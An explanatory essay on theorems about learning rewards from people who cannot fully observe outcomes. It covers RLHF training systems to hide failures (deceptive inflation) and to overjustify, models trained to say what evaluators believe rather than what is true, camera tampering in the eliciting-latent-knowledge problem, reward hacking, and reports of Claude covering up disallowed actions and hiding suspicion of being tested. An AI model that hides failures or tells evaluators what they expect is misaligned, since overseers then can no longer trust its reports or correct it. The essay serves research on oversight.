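Hiding failures looks best to the ranker whenever *p* is below 5/7, or about 71%, so even a quite suspicious ranker can teach the system to hide its failures. At *p* = 0.4, she values an empty log at −2.8 when the outcome behind it is worth −7, an overestimate of 4.2. This happens half the time, so hiding failures is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 2.1 compared with zero for trying openly.

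More suspicion would fix this case but cause a different error when the installation is harder and succeeds only 40% of the time. Trying openly is now worth −0.6, so the system should skip the job. But a ranker with *p* = 0.9 sees an empty log as worth −6.3, so the system learns to try openly. Making an attempt that isn't worthwhile just to show that nothing is hidden is called overjustification. No value of *p* would teach the system to skip. Skipping always leaves an empty log, while trying and hiding any failure leaves either an empty log or a success message, so hiding always looks better to the ranker.

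In the paper's second example, by contrast, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and only a failure does. The system can also print a long report, which the user would rather not see. A trusting ranker assumes that an empty log means success, so the system learns to skip the work. A suspicious ranker teaches it to print the report. Neither teaches it to install the software quietly, because a quiet attempt leaves at best the same empty log that skipping guarantees, and may leave an error message. Lang and colleagues trained systems on the choices of a simulated ranker while varying her beliefs and the penalties. The policy switched exactly where the formula predicted in the first example, and all but four of the results matched the prediction in the second.

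Even a clever ranker cannot, in general, compensate for what she can't see by changing her answers. In another example adapted from the paper, a system looks after a garden and the ranker sees only photographs. The system can water lightly, water thoroughly or flood the garden. Thorough watering is best, even though it occasionally causes a flood. When it doesn't, the photographs look the same as after light watering, so the reward model gives both the same score whatever the ranker says. If she ranks these photographs above those of a flooded garden, the system waters lightly, because that never causes a flood. If she ranks them below, it floods the garden.

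The problem would disappear if the ranker knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. If she knew that the system always hid its failures, she would read every empty log as a failure, and hiding would appear to have its true value, −0.5. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and a ranker who already knew that much about the system's behaviour would have little need for the logs.

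### When the learner knows what the ranker believes

So far the learner has ignored the ranker's guesses. Suppose instead that it knows exactly what she believes after each observation. It can then look for returns that would explain her choices given those beliefs. In the first installation example with *p* = 0.4, her choices show that an empty log is worth −2.8 to her, on a scale where a success is 6 and a visible failure is −5. So the learner knows that

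0.6 × (value of skipping) + 0.4 × (value of a hidden failure) = −2.8.

The true values, 0 and −7, satisfy this equation, but so do −6 and 2. With the second pair, hiding failures would be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, making it the best policy. Comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases that can produce an empty log, so the ranker would make the same choices with either pair, and more comparisons wouldn't help.

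In the general theorem, a matrix **B** represents the ranker's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each outcome. Multiplying **B** by the list of true returns gives the apparent values. The kernel of **B** is the set of changes to the returns that leave every apparent value the same, such as subtracting 6 from the return for skipping and adding 9 to the return for a hidden failure. Some of these changes may be impossible, because returns must be sums of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from the usual constant, the changes the comparisons can't rule out are exactly those in the kernel that sums of rewards can produce. They call this set the ambiguity.

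The second condition can help a great deal. In the paper's second example, the system installs Python, a programming language, and can then add a package called NumPy. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the system stopped there or that it also installed NumPy without logging it. Suppose stopping at once is worth 0, a visible NumPy failure at the start is worth −1, and installing Python followed by a visible NumPy failure is worth 0. A NumPy failure lowers the value by 1 wherever it happens, so Python alone must be worth 1. If the ranker values the ambiguous log at 3.5 and thinks the two explanations equally likely, then Python with NumPy must be worth 6. No log unambiguously showed NumPy installing silently, but the other logs contained enough parts of that outcome for the learner to work out its value.

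Random noise is also less of an obstacle than concealment. Suppose a gauge reads "safe" or "unsafe" and is right nine times in ten. A ranker who initially considers both outcomes equally likely values a "safe" reading at 0.9 times the value of the safe outcome plus 0.1 times the value of the unsafe one. For an "unsafe" reading, the weights are reversed. These two averages are enough to recover the difference in value between the outcomes. A gauge that always read "safe" would give only one average, which is not enough to recover it.

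Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four simulated cases. They gave one learner the ranker's exact beliefs, while the other used standard RLHF.

| Case | Standard RLHF | Learner given the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures can be hidden; success 50% likely; ranker 50% sure that an empty log hides a failure | Hide failures | Hide failures | Try openly |
| The same; success 10% likely; ranker 90% sure | Try openly | Skip | Skip |
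| Success is silent; 50% likely; ranker 90% sure that silence means success | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| The same; ranker 10% sure | Print a long report | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the learner given the beliefs found it in three cases. That learner failed in the first case because of the remaining ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was suppressing error messages. The comparisons determine only the average value of these two kinds of success, so a learner can overvalue success with suppression and end up encouraging suppression. The second case has the same ambiguity, and the paper attributes the good result there to luck, so the theory explains only two of the three successes. The problems were also tiny and used an artificial ranker, so the results don't show how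 the method would work with real people.

Lang and colleagues suggest researching whether a learner could respond to the ambiguity by being cautious. In the first installation example, trying openly is worth 0.5 under every set of values that fits the comparisons, since both of its results are visible. A system that picked the option with the best worst case would choose it, and would be right. But if success were only 40% likely, the same rule would still favour trying openly over skipping, because a learner with only the average can't rule out that skipping is terrible. This caution favours whatever people can see, so it can bring overjustification back.

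Nobody will know a ranker's beliefs exactly. The paper proves that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the errors in the returns depends on how close the problem is to being ambiguous. In the Python example, if the ranker gives quiet success a probability of 0.50 and the learner assumes 0.46, it estimates the return at about 6.4 instead of 6. If she gives it 0.05 and the learner assumes 0.01, the error in the belief is the same size, but the estimate is 26. An outcome that the ranker thinks is unlikely has little effect on her choices, so the learner has to scale up that effect to infer the return, which also scales up any error in the assumed beliefs.

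### Beliefs about features

For anything larger than these examples, a ranker can't hold a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that she thinks in terms of features, such as whether a task succeeded. Each feature is present in an outcome to some degree, and the return is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature. When she sees an observation, she forms a belief about the degree to which each feature is present, and she values the observation by the same sum, using the degrees she believes.

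In a well-known experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The people judging the videos sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. Standard RLHF rewards the hand for being in front of the ball, but a learner that is also given what the judges believed they saw can attribute their praise to grasping.

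The installation example has three natural features: success, failure and a misled user. Skipping has none of them, so it is worth 0. Lang and Forré simplify by letting the ranker report values as numbers. A success message is worth 6 and an error message is worth −5, which gives the values of the first two features. With *p* = 0.4, an empty log is worth 0.4 × (−5 + value of a misled user) = −2.8, so misleading the user is worth −2. The assumption that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, apart from the misled user, removes the ambiguity. The same assumption would help with the hidden genocide. If a genocide is equally bad whether or not the pictures show it, the ranker's value for pictures that do show one reveals how bad a hidden one would be.

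But if it never occurs to the ranker that the system might hide a failure, then *p* is 0, an empty log looks worth 0, and her answers contain no information about misled users. In general, the ambiguity arises because how much she likes each feature could change without altering her judgement of any observation. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs complete when no such change would affect the return of any possible outcome. A model is complete if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features she believes are present after various observations. So she doesn't need to see every outcome, but each feature has to affect her judgement of some observation, and separately enough from the others for the learner to tell them apart. The well-read Londoner of 1700 would not meet this condition for antibiotic resistance, because it would not affect their judgement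 of anything they observed.

Developers don't have a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. They allow a substitute model if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows, and is itself complete. The first condition holds if a linear translation from the substitute's features to the person's fits her beliefs about what she observes. They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model, because researchers have had some success translating such models' internal activity into concepts that people recognise.

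The proposal includes no experiments, and its two requirements conflict. Adding features makes a substitute more likely to contain the ones people use, but gives the learner more unknowns to determine from the same judgements. At the other extreme, a model with the single feature "goodness" would fit anyone perfectly, but developers could build it only if they already knew how good every outcome is. The approach is useful only where it is easier to find out what people believe than what they want. If rankers could ask the system what it had done and trust the answer, much of this modelling would be unnecessary.

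The learner may also have incomplete information. A user who writes "fine, thanks" might be satisfied or might have given up. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model that uses only the latest message must give both cases the same score. A model that tracks the user's probable state over the whole conversation can tell them apart.

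### Inferring values and mistakes together

If a learner knows neither the ranker's beliefs nor her values, it can explain the same evaluation with different combinations of the two. For example, a ranker who thinks an empty log has a 40% chance of hiding a failure, and who values a hidden failure at −7, would value the log at −2.8. So would a ranker who puts the chance at 80% and the value at −3.5, or the chance at 10% and the value at −28.

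In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that the problem is worse when people may also make mistakes in reasoning. They split a person into a reward function, which contains her values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. The learner tries to infer both parts from complete knowledge of what she would do in every situation. Any reward function fits her behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

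A commuter always drives home by the slow coastal road. He may like the view and plan well. He may want to get home quickly and be wrong about which road is faster. Or he may hate everything about the drive and always choose the option he likes least. Watching him on other roads doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can also account for what he does there.

Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The paper measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the commuter must together contain a full description of his behaviour, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than that description. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer. One is that he gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he does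 and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward. On this account he never makes a mistake. A sensible explanation has to specify which of his actions are mistakes, which takes more information. Reversing both parts of the sensible explanation, so that he wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what he wants, makes it only slightly longer.

This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results semi-formal. They also cite a theorem that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it treats every reward function as possible, including ones no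 human has ever had.

People do work out what others want. They recognise a slip of the tongue, or a gambler chasing his losses, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these must be built into a learner because it can't get them from behaviour. Asking people doesn't avoid this, since an answer is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that people choose the better option more often than not, which rules out the commuter who is perfectly bad at getting what he wants. That assumption doesn't help when people make the same mistake consistently, as everyone watching the robot hand from one angle would.

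### Mistaking a means for an end

The hidden part of an outcome may also lie in the future. In RLHF, people often compare short clips of behaviour, and they judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure in a grid. The robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, so both contain zero reward, but people will prefer the clip where it moves towards the treasure. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), research from 2022 found that a clip's regret (how far the behaviour falls short of the best available) predicts people's choices better than its total reward does.

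A learner that assumes people are adding up the rewards in each clip will treat approaching the treasure as good in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study how much harm this does. They distinguish a state's reward from its value, which also counts the rewards a person expects to follow. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge them by value, and the comparisons link all the states. The standard method then learns each state's value and uses it as the reward.

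Rewarding a system for reaching states that people think are promising can make it perform badly, as their three-state example shows. Suppose a system is waiting, and at each step it has a 1% chance of reaching an unpleasant task with a reward of −1. It can stay on the task or finish it, which earns a reward of 100 and returns it to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward model gives the task a score of 5 because it leads to something good. Finishing each round then scores 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the task forever scores 5 per step. The system therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

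Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, has the same result if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They expect similar problems wherever a system can't often return to the best states but can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. Something similar happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Short periods of resisting a compulsion are a step towards recovery, so transcripts containing them score well. A cured patient leaves and gives the therapist no further reward. The therapist may therefore keep asking for one-minute efforts and never move on to longer ones.

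The theorem covers only the three-state example, and a developer would probably notice a therapist whose patients never recovered. Some forms of the confusion also do less harm. The paper cites Knox and colleagues' finding that the best policy stays the same if the reward model learns exactly how much worse each action is than the best one. In their experiments, however, a reward model that learned this only approximately performed poorly.

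Van Roy describes a remedy that assumes people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns both from their choices. This again requires knowing what people believe, since the value they give the last state depends on what they expect the system to do next. Someone who overestimates a driverless car's skill on ice will prefer the clip where it turns onto the mountain road. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds the loss from one such mistake in a simple setting where the system learns about each situation separately. There, the loss depends on how often the system gets into the misjudged situation and how much worse the wrong action is. The paper notes that the argument fails for neural networks, where a mistaken belief about one situation can change behaviour in others.

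The remedy also works best when some clips include the event that people care about. If the town with the nuclear waste compared ten-year plans for the store, every plan would end long before a leak in the year 5000. The voters' choices would show which plans they found promising. They might prefer plans with yearly inspections, but a learner couldn't tell from this whether they wanted the inspections for their own sake or only to prevent the leak.

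## Theorems on asking an AI system about facts the evaluator cannot check

A ranker who can't tell why a log is empty could ask the system that produced it. In the installation example, a ranker who thinks there is a 40% chance that an empty log hides a failure values the log at −2.8. If the system admits that it hid a failure, she values the log at −7 instead. She then values hiding failures correctly, at −0.5 compared with 0.5 for trying openly, and her rankings train the system to try openly.

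But the system might give whatever answer she already thinks most likely. She thinks it probably skipped the job, so it tells her that it did. If she believes it, she values the empty log at 0. Hiding failures then looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, up from 1.6 when she couldn't ask, so asking has made her rankings worse.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The model may represent this tampering internally, since predicting visible facts often requires representing hidden ones. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted under the same title, Christiano gives the example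 of a video model that infers the speed of objects to predict the next frame. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train such a model to report the facts it represents about events off camera.

The obvious method is to ask an AI system questions that people can answer and reward it for answering correctly. A system that reports what it believes would do well, but so would one that says what the person asking would believe. Asking whether the system is honest doesn't distinguish them, because the second would also say yes, which is what the person hopes to hear. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that removing every mistake from the training answers doesn't distinguish them either, since both would still earn full reward.

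The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, limited the goal to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. The report uses a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training and a "breaker" looks for a case where it works badly. The builder's attempts to collect richer training data all failed. The center then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new ideas. It paid out $70,000 for proposals from 8 of 25 entrants, but described counterexamples that it thought would break several of the approaches.

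### The weather reporter

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to defeat a whole class of proposals at once, rather than one at a time as a breaker's counterexample does. They describe the system's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each variable, nodes for the system's decision and its training score, and arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the system has that variable's value when it decides.

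In the main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. It scores 1 for stating a measurement correctly and 0 otherwise. Nobody measured the sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to them. The system may therefore be able to work out from the measurements whether the sun was shining. But the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score, because developers can't reward a correct answer about something they didn't observe.

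Whether a variable is observable or latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. Observers with the same data can also differ in what they can infer from it. Suppose a drone sends its operator all its camera footage and laser distance readings. The shapes of the objects around the drone are latent for both of them, but the drone's software can infer the shapes from the readings. The operator can't interpret the readings, so another instrument, such as a telescope, would not solve his problem.

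The theorems concern systems that are "robustly capable", meaning that they choose the best-scoring policy even when conditions change. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", while the developers check answers against a second station. A robustly capable system that learns of the jam stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from all its other information.

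### Honesty and truthfulness

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to spot whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong and he follows them, his call is honest but not truthful, because he lacked information. Another referee has perfect linesmen but falsely believes that somebody bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but not truthful, even though he had all the information he needed, because he had a wrong model of where it came from.

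Their first theorem shows that honesty and truthfulness coincide when a system's observations settle the answer and the system is capable enough, because its best guess is then always true. This relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that a system performing almost perfectly under a wide enough range of conditions must have learned nearly the right causal model. The probability it gives to the true answer therefore approaches 1, and once that probability passes one half, the true answer is its best guess. This is encouraging because developers can't see a system's beliefs but can sometimes check whether its answers are true.

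Defining honesty by a system's best guess leaves out information that rankers need. If a system thinks there is a 10% chance that the town's nuclear waste will leak by the year 5000, its honest answer to "will it leak?" is no, though the voters would surely want to know about the 10% chance. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers because chatbots mostly make plain assertions, and they accept that other readings of a question would need other definitions.

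Researchers can already reward honest probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which compares a forecaster's stated probabilities with what happens and gives her the highest score on average if she states her real beliefs. But someone has to observe the outcome, and nobody voting in the town will live long enough to do so. The rule also rewards honesty only in the forecasts it scores, and the developers need a system that stays honest when nobody is scoring it.

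### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose an engineer labels short programs as correct or incorrect, and a system scores 1 whenever its answer matches the label. One program in ten has a time zone bug that the engineer never notices. The system matches 90% of the labels if it knows about these bugs and reports them, and 100% if it instead predicts what the engineer will think.

Friedl and colleagues' second theorem generalises this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. It becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would give. Christiano and colleagues had called this a human simulator, and the new name also covers evaluators that are not people.

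A mistake is "learnable" if the system's best guess about the label differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer misses 30% of time-zone bugs, and the system can't predict which, "incorrect" still matches the label 70% of the time, so it remains the answer most likely to match. If the engineer misses 60%, "correct" becomes the more likely match. So for yes-or-no questions, occasional slips are harmless, and a known weakness does harm only if it produces the wrong label more often than the right one. But evaluators probably fail most of the time on the outcomes that matter here, as the daughter would if she judged the nursing homes from the tours.

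The third theorem, which gives the paper its title, shows that an obvious remedy, training only on programs that the engineer is sure to label correctly, doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 simple programs correctly. A system that reports the truth and a system that predicts the engineer's labels both score 10,000, and ten million more simple programs would not distinguish them. If both then receive a program in which someone has hidden a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot, the first system answers "incorrect" and the second answers "correct".

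The general proof follows the same steps. A system could aim to say what is true or to say what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator never errs in training, both goals lead to the same answers there, so a system that always says what the evaluator believes gets a perfect training score. A training method that may produce any system with a perfect score may therefore produce this one, which will answer dishonestly wherever the evaluator errs outside training. Armstrong and Mindermann's commuter showed the same difficulty with people, since his driving fitted several different sets of values.

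### How much the theorems rule out

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. The theorem also requires that the training be indifferent between robustly capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. If neural networks reliably learned to report the truth, and developers had good evidence of this, the condition would fail and the theorem would not apply.

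The theorem proves that a dishonest system is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often real training would produce one, which is hard to guess. Reporting the truth could be easier to learn than simulating the evaluator, because a simulator has to work out both what is true and what the evaluator would miss. But language models start by learning to predict human writing, which prepares them well for predicting what an evaluator will think.

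Developers could also try to break the tie by having a colleague plant subtle bugs in some of the programs and correct the engineer's labels. A system that predicted the engineer's judgments would then score lower. However, a system could still learn to predict what the colleague knows, and it would then not report flaws that neither of them had noticed. Formally, the colleague has become part of the evaluator, and the theorem applies again wherever the new evaluator errs. In practice, each such step might still be worth taking, since it leaves fewer cases in which a simulator could mislead anyone.

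Several of the paper's assumptions make the problem easier than it is. The system and the developers use the same set of variables, so every question means the same thing to both, and the model has no counterpart to the Londoner of 1700. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, calls mapping between an AI's world-model and a person's the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues show that problems remain even without this difficulty. They also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic.

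The first two theorems also assume that an answer affects only the score. This assumption fails if a forecast of a leak persuades the town to reject the waste store, because an unbuilt store can't leak. The third theorem doesn't require this assumption.

Another limit is that each question asks for the value of one variable. Even if the system were perfectly honest, the daughter choosing a nursing home would learn about the sedation only if she thought to ask about the night shift.

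### Reading a system's internal activity

All of this concerns training that judges a system by its answers. Developers can also record a neural network's internal activity as long lists of numbers called activations. If they could read the system's beliefs from these numbers, they could compare those beliefs with what the system says.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations while it processes many texts about, for example, cats, average them to find a direction that represents cats, and measure how far new activations point in that direction. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score, and probes that detect it while the models are running. But a probe for truth needs examples that people have labelled true or false, and in those examples, what is true matches what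 people believe. The probe may therefore detect human belief instead of truth, which is the same ambiguity as between the honest system and the simulator.

More ambitious attempts to map everything a network represents have had disappointing results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers began looking in 2023 for combinations of neurons that each stood for one concept, but the maps were vague and generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team had shifted by December 2025 from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

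Results on individual neurons have been more encouraging. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, quotes an estimate that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The commentary calls this an important update but expresses doubt that interpretability will soon be solved. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons also help auditors find behaviours that someone has deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

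The method closest to eliciting latent knowledge translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. They train the pair by rewarding accurate rebuilding. The pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means rebuilding each activation perfectly.

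This avoids the problem with probes, because nobody has to label what an activation means. It can also reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the translations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

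The translations aren't reliable in detail. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, one might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can catch such errors by reading the passage, but they have no similar check on a translation that reports a belief. They used the method to look for cases where Claude suspected it was being tested and didn't say so. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, but they found that the translations mentioned it more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. That is decent evidence that the method picks up something real, but the comparison depends on people knowing which conversations are tests. They couldn't make such a comparison for a fact that nobody knows.

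Demand for these tools is growing anyway. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

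Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use such methods during training to reward a system when its answers match what its activations show. The translator would then be part of the evaluator. If the system could learn to predict the translator's mistakes, the second theorem would apply to the translator as it did to the engineer.

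## Theorems on how the cost of specifying values grows with the number of outcomes

Even a ranker who sees every outcome in full and never makes a mistake may have too many outcomes to rank. Suppose we describe a nursing home by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a garden and whether it sedates its residents. That gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible homes.

Each comparison has two possible answers, so Q comparisons can distinguish at most 2^Q rankings. The 1,048,576 homes can be ranked in 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 1,048,576 ways, and telling all these rankings apart takes at least about 19.5 million comparisons. At ten seconds each, this would take the daughter 27 years of full-time work. She could find the best home without ranking the others, but she would still need 1,048,575 comparisons, because every other home must lose at least one comparison.

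If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of utility, whatever the other features are, twenty weights determine the whole ranking. With fifty features, fifty weights are enough to rank more than a million billion homes.

### Valuing features one at a time

Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, explain when this shortcut is legitimate, drawing on results from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work on decisions with several objectives. Their example is a person who cares only about health and wealth, with these utilities:

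| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

Her preferences about health are "utility independent" of wealth. She prefers whichever gamble gives her the better chance of being healthy, whether she is rich or poor. Her preferences about wealth are likewise utility independent of health. But adding up separate weights requires a stronger condition, additive independence, which means that she cares only about her chance of getting each feature and not about whether she gets them together.

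She doesn't meet this condition. A lottery that makes all four combinations equally likely is worth (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2 to her. A coin toss that gives her both health and wealth on heads and neither on tails is worth 2.5. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so someone with additive utility would be indifferent between them.

A learner that assumed additivity would add the value of health alone, 2, to the value of wealth alone, 1, and value the two together at 3. It would then value the coin toss at 1.5 and predict that she prefers certain health, when she prefers the toss. Asking her to rank the four combinations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the learner already ranks them correctly.

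Multiplying instead of adding captures this interaction with few extra numbers. If h is 1 when she is healthy and 0 otherwise, and w is defined the same way for wealth, her utility is (2h + 1)(w + 1) − 1. Keeney and Raiffa showed that if every group of features is utility independent of the rest, a person's utility is either a sum or a product of functions of single features. A product of twenty functions needs about as few numbers as a sum. But if the condition holds only for each single feature, every combination of features may need its own constant, which can eliminate the saving.

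Bacchus and Grove offer a middle course, in which they draw a graph with a line between any two features that interact. The utility function is then a sum of smaller functions, one for each group of features that all have lines to one another. If each of the twenty features interacts only with its neighbours in a row, 19 tables of four entries are enough. Letting every pair interact takes 210 numbers, and letting every group of three interact as well takes 1,350, still far fewer than a million.

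Somebody has to judge which features interact. Bacchus and Grove think people are fairly good at this, and that seems right for familiar things. The daughter can say that a garden doesn't change how she feels about sedation without comparing thousands of homes. But her judgement also covers homes that nobody has compared, and it could be wrong about those. The Londoner of 1700 could hardly have said whether a thinner ozone layer makes antibiotic resistance worse.

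### How many questions it takes

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, prove how much the assumption of separate weights can reduce the information needed. They consider outcomes scored on d objectives, where more of any objective is never worse. If nothing else is known about two people's utilities, the number of bits needed to find the outcome with the highest total utility can grow exponentially with d.

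The proof uses outcomes that do equally well on exactly half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. With 20 objectives there are 184,756 of these, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. Each does better than any other on some objective and worse on another, so knowing that more is better doesn't help to rank them. Suppose each of two people finds some of these outcomes acceptable and the rest worthless. The best outcome is one that both accept, if there is one. Computer scientists had already proved that finding out whether two people have any acceptable outcome in common requires, in the worst case, communicating a number of bits proportional to the number of possible outcomes.

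This standard is demanding because it requires the exact optimum for people whose utilities are all-or-nothing and follow no pattern. To reach half the best possible total, it would be enough to ask one of them to name an outcome she accepts.

If each person's utility is a weighted sum of d objectives, the minimum number of comparisons is only of order d log(1/ε), where ε is the largest acceptable error in the utility of any outcome. This is because roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights differ enough to matter, and each answer (better, worse or equal) can at best cut the remaining possibilities to a third. For 20 objectives and an error of 0.05, this gives about 52 questions, ignoring a constant. Making the error ten times smaller adds about 40.

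Practical methods come reasonably close to this minimum. Whenever a person prefers A to B, a learner can discard every set of weights that would rank B higher, then choose the next question to rule out as many of the remaining sets as possible. Using such a method, Zilberstein and colleagues needed about 40 questions per participant to learn weights for six objectives of heart-transplant policy.

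These savings depend on choosing the questions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that a learner given a fixed collection of comparisons can efficiently learn to predict the answers to similar ones. For many collections, though, it can't recover the weights, even if every answer is correct. Suppose the homes in each pair that the daughter compared differed a lot in cleanliness and only slightly in cost. Cleanliness would decide every answer, so a learner could predict her choices well without knowing how much she cares about cost. That missing knowledge would matter only when the learner had to choose between two clean homes with very different fees.

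### Features left out of the objective

Twenty weights are enough only if the list of twenty features is complete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the list is incomplete. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

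Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because these are easier to measure. Suppose that the service starts with little of either and that no attribute can fall below zero:

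| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves throughout, but true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Designers who checked the service while true utility was still rising would have good reason to be pleased with it.

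Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it to gain more of the attributes in the objective. Whether this is harmful depends on two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and some missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. Utility then ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the designers chose to include.

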